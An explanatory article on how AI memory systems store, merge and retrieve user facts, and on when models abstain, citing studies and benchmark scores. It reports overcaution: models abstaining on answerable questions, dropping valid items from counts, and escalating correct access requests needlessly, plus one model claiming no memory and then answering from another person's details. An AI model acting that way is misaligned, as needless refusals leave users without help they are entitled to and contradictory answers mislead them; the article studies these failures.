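*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides a memory system's work into three operations. After a conversation, a language model summarises it, keeping the facts that seem worth remembering. The system then stores each fact, which may mean adding an entry, merging the fact with an old entry, or deleting an entry that the fact contradicts. When the user later asks a question, the system retrieves the entries closest to it in meaning and adds them to the model's input.

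Suppose a user mentions in January that they live at 12 Elm Street, and in June that they have moved to 40 Mill Lane. In September they ask the assistant to put their address on a form. The table shows the intended outcome and four other possible outcomes.

| What happened | What the search returns | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| The system stored the move | Mill Lane | Use Mill Lane |
| The user never mentioned an address | Nothing | Say that it has no address, and ask |
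| The system deleted Elm Street in June but failed to store Mill Lane | Nothing | Say that it has no address, and ask |
| The system stored Mill Lane, but the search missed it | Nothing | Search again in other words, and ask only if that fails |
| The user moved but never said so | Elm Street | Give Elm Street with its date, and ask if it is still right |

An empty search result doesn't show which of the three causes applies, so the model can accurately say "I can't find your address", but "you never told me your address" would be true in only one of the three cases. A second search may find an entry the first one missed, and a log of deletions would show that a deleted entry once existed.

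Memory systems often lose facts by accident. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LongMemEval*, found that ChatGPT usually recorded a fact immediately but often altered it later when compressing the history. Spencer (2026), in *Ground Truth First*, used invented users to test a memory system with a fixed size limit. The system answered 96% of questions about early events correctly with three weeks of history but only 72% with nine weeks, because it had dropped old entries to make room.

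Keeping the old address can also lower accuracy. Spencer's system got 72 of 81 answers right when it returned old and new values as separate dated entries, and 79 of 81 when it described the change in prose.

*Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) describes a simulated user who had seen three doctors and asked how many they had visited. One system read the ten conversations its search had picked out and replied that no doctor visits were recorded. A wider search ranked the three relevant conversations 13th, 15th and 16th, and a model that read all 16 answered correctly. The model that read only ten would have been right to abstain, since it had none of the evidence, but the abstention would have been needless from the user's point of view because the answer was in the system's memory.

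### LongMemEval's abstention questions

LongMemEval, released in October 2024, became a standard test of this kind of memory. It has 500 questions about long chat histories. Wu and colleagues rewrote 30 of them to ask about something the user never mentioned, so the right reply is "I don't know". A language model simulated the conversations that hold the evidence, and people edited about 70% of them.

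The table gives scores from October 2026. The first two rows come from *MemStrata* (Yadav, 2026), and the rest come from Chanhnourack, who gave several models the same retrieved conversations.

| Memory system and model | Answerable questions right (of 470) | Proper abstentions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| MemStrata, Qwen 3.8 27B | 435 | 28 |
| Letta, Qwen 3.8 27B | 409 | 29 |
| Archivist, Claude Opus 5 | 452 | 27 |
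| Archivist, GPT-6.1 Sol | 448 | 26 |
| Archivist, Kimi K3 | 444 | 21 |
| Archivist, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 407 | 29 |

*MutMem* (2026) reports 431 correct answers to answerable questions and 28 correct abstentions on unanswerable ones. Most systems now abstain on about nine in ten of the unanswerable questions, including some systems that are much weaker at answering. An older Letta set-up, limited to 8,000 tokens of retrieved text, answered only 359 questions correctly but also abstained correctly on 28.

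Thirty questions are too few to rank systems this close together. A score of 28 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 79% to 98%. The choice of judge also affects scores by more than most of the gaps between systems in the table. GPT-4o accepted 27 of Claude Opus 5's replies as proper abstentions, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepted 20 of the same replies. A third judge, GLM-5.3, rejected five that GPT-4o had accepted. In three of those five, Claude Opus 5 had corrected the question's premise and then answered the corrected question.

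The 30 questions cover only facts that the user never mentioned. If a system deletes or misses a fact, the question still counts as answerable, and "I don't know" scores the same as a false answer. The totals can therefore hide needless refusals. When Chanhnourack ran Grok 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort, its total fell from 476 to 461. The model itself caused 16 of the newly lost answers, and 15 of those showed too much scepticism, such as abstaining on an answerable question or leaving valid items out of a count. Its score on the abstention questions rose by one. (Its access to tools changed at the same time, so the extra reasoning may not be the cause.)

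Retrieving more conversations helped only with the answerable questions. GPT-6.1 Sol got 428 of them right when it read at most ten conversations, and 448 when it read up to 16 with an index of the evidence. It correctly abstained on 26 questions both times. Yadav and Chanhnourack both developed their systems using these questions, so the scores may be lower on new ones.

Spencer found much less abstention. The most accurate system abstained in only 8 of 972 answers, and 93.9% of its errors were specific wrong answers, compared with 62.7% for the least accurate system. The most accurate system still gave the fewest specific wrong answers because it made so few errors overall.

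### Deciding what to store

A memory system can also abstain before anyone asks a question, by not storing a doubtful statement. *When to Remember, When to Abstain* (Owolabi, Gupta and Wang, 2026) studied this in a Meta system that builds a memory from a user's existing content before the first conversation. The system extracted 4,715 statements from 100 synthetic personas.

Each statement came with a category and a confidence score. A language model then judged whether the source supported it. The model found support for 77.9% of statements about a person's values and beliefs, and for 96.2% of all other statements. An extractor that reads about someone's hobbies can easily infer a principle that the person never expressed.

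The researchers compared storing every candidate statement with applying a confidence threshold, either to every category or only to values and beliefs. They set each threshold to give the highest share of supported statements while keeping at least 80% of all candidates. The table scales the results to 1,000 candidates, and its last column estimates how many of the source's important facts remained in memory.

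| Rule | Stored | Supported | Unsupported | Source facts covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 1,000 | 922 | 78 | 85% |
| One threshold for all categories | 818 | 768 | 50 | 70% |
| Threshold for values and beliefs only | 803 | 771 | 32 | 83% |

With the targeted rule, 4.0% of stored statements lacked support, compared with 6.2% under the general threshold and 7.8% with no filter. It also kept far more of the important facts.

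But the targeted rule worked by removing almost the whole category. Values and beliefs made up about 215 of every 1,000 candidates, and the rule discarded 197 of them. About 151 of those 197 had support, so the rule removed roughly three supported statements for each unsupported one.

Owolabi and colleagues measured what the system stored but did not ask it any questions, so the rule's effect on false answers and needless refusals is unknown. It would probably reduce false answers about a user's values and increase needless refusals to answer questions about them. It would make little difference to questions about facts such as an address, because the threshold does not apply to them.

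Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If an answer based on a stored statement is right whenever the statement has support, even the least confident group of value statements, with about 59% support, is worth keeping at a penalty of c = 1. At c = 3, the break-even probability is 75%, so the system should drop that group but keep the most confident one, which has about 90% support. The support rates also depend on which model judges the statements. On a sample of the same statements, Gemini 2.5 Pro found support for 84% of the value statements and GPT-5 for 62%.

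### How merging turns hearsay into fact

A system could store a doubtful statement along with the doubt instead of discarding it. However, *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) used constructed scenarios to show that memory products often lose the doubt when they rewrite conversations as facts. For example, a user remarks that Alice was promoted to admin, and the memory product Mem0 records that Alice's clearance is admin. Mem0 and a second product, LangMem, each did this with all five phrasings tested, while a store that kept every message word for word never did. "I might be moving to Mill Lane" could similarly become "The user lives at Mill Lane".

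Rewriting also removes the source of a claim, so Kwon tested the effects of attribution and hedging separately. An agent had to grant, deny or escalate requests for access, and its memory falsely described Alice as an admin. When the memory stated this flatly, all five models granted 81% of the requests. Attributing the claim to a user made no difference to four of them. When the memory described Alice as "probably" an admin, two models granted nothing, two granted 40% and one granted 24%. "Reportedly" had almost no effect, and four models treated it exactly like a flat statement.

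A record can also go out of date without anyone making a mistake. Kwon built conversations in which Alice really had been an admin but later lost that clearance. If the same conversation included the correction, both products updated the record and the agent granted none of the requests. If it didn't, both products kept the old claim as a plain fact, and the agent granted 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. An assistant would likewise rely on an old address if the user moved and never mentioned it.

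Marking the record as unverified is an obvious remedy. The agent abstains by escalating, so the table compares false answers with needless refusals.

| Model | Wrong record, no mark: granted wrongly | Wrong record, marked: granted wrongly | Correct record, marked: escalated needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 19% |
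| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 77% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 77% | 0% |

The two Claude models acted on the mark but escalated many requests needlessly, and the other three mostly ignored it. A stronger instruction, not to trust the record at all, stopped every wrong grant but made all five models escalate every request, even when the record was correct. The agent had no other information, so it could not tell whether a record was correct.

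Two other remedies worked better. Kwon told the model that writes the memory to preserve the speaker's degree of certainty. This cut wrong grants based on hearsay from 45% to 10% and caused no needless escalations when the speaker had been sure. Giving the agent a reliable staff directory to check against eliminated both kinds of error in the three models tested. There is rarely a second source for checking a user's address, so the nearest equivalent is to ask the user.

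Spencer's results are more favourable to keeping the source. When the memory stored other people's claims as claims and named who made them, the model repeated none of 14 planted falsehoods in 42 attempts. When the memory stored such claims as facts, the model repeated some of the falsehoods. Kwon's explanation for why labels fail may account for the difference. A model can ignore a label attached to a confident sentence more easily than doubt that is part of the claim itself.

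### Details about someone else

A search can also return a true and current fact about the wrong person. Garg and colleagues tested this with invented biographies written by a language model. In one example, they stored the fact that Yuki Tanaka refuses shellfish because of an allergy, then asked whether Noah Brooks eats shellfish. The memory contained nothing about Brooks, so the model should have abstained. About half of the 300 questions in this part of the test were like this.

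All four memory systems did well on them. Errors became more common as the researchers raised the number of retrieved entries from 5 to 20, which brought in more people's details. The model sometimes replied that it did not remember the person, then answered based on someone else's habits. A grader that checked only for "I don't remember" would miss this error.

Retrieving more entries helped when an answer required several facts, such as all the kinds of hat a user likes to wear. It could also help an assistant find an address it had missed, but could lead it to put the user's sister's address on the form. Garg and colleagues attribute these mix-ups to the answering model, not the memory systems. On their other tests, the answering model rarely misused the entries it was given, and retrieving more of them did not make such errors significantly more common.

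### Declining to use a memory

An assistant can reject a retrieved memory and still answer the question. Iscan (2026), in *Learning When to Remember*, built a controller that decides when a coding agent should do this. The agent's memory holds past errors and their fixes. Python reports a missing module both when the agent has activated the wrong virtual environment and when the search path is wrong. The stored fix for one fault won't repair the other, and may lead the agent to edit the wrong files.

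The controller looks at 16 measures, including how closely the error messages match and how often similar memories have misled the agent before. It can insert the memory, summarise several, ask for feedback, or leave memory out. Its rewards are:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| The agent used the memory, and a check confirmed the fix | +2 |
| The agent used the memory, and the user accepted it | +1 |
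| The controller correctly withheld a memory | +0.5 |
| The user rejected the memory | −1 |
| The controller inserted a wrong or unsafe memory | −4 |

A small deduction for time and tokens also applies. Ignoring that, suppose a memory is right with probability p, a right one leads to a confirmed fix, and a wrong one costs 4. Withholding earns 0.5 only if the memory is wrong. Inserting the memory is then better when

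2p − 4(1 − p) > 0.5(1 − p), or p > 4.5 / 6.5 ≈ 69%.

If a right memory earns only the +1 for acceptance, the threshold rises to 82%.

In 32 cases where a stored memory looked relevant but wasn't, ordinary retrieval inserted one every time, and the controller never did. But in a wider test of 56 cases, the controller withheld memory every time, and 24 of those decisions (42.9%) were wrong. A rule that never used memory would have scored the same on both tests. In a replay of stored feedback, the controller abstained only 35% of the time and inserted no wrong memories. All the outcomes came from fixed labels, not a live coding agent, so the study doesn't show whether the controller leads to better repairs.

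Iscan counts withholding a memory as abstention, but the coding agent can still answer by reading the error message and repairing the fault itself. For a private fact, the memory is often the only source, so an assistant that rejects a doubtful address has nothing else to base an answer on. Kwon's agent was in that position until it had the staff directory.

Apart from Iscan's replayed coding cases, the studies above tested memory on synthetic conversations, personas or scenarios. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 27,218 messages from ten real people's conversations with an AI companion, reworded to protect the users' identities. In a random sample, only 3.4% of the users' messages depended on anything outside the current exchange. Yet models brought up the past 10–14 percentage points more often when the prompt called earlier messages "memories" instead of "earlier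 messages", even when the reply needed nothing from the past. In ordinary conversation, then, a model should ignore most retrieved memories and still reply.
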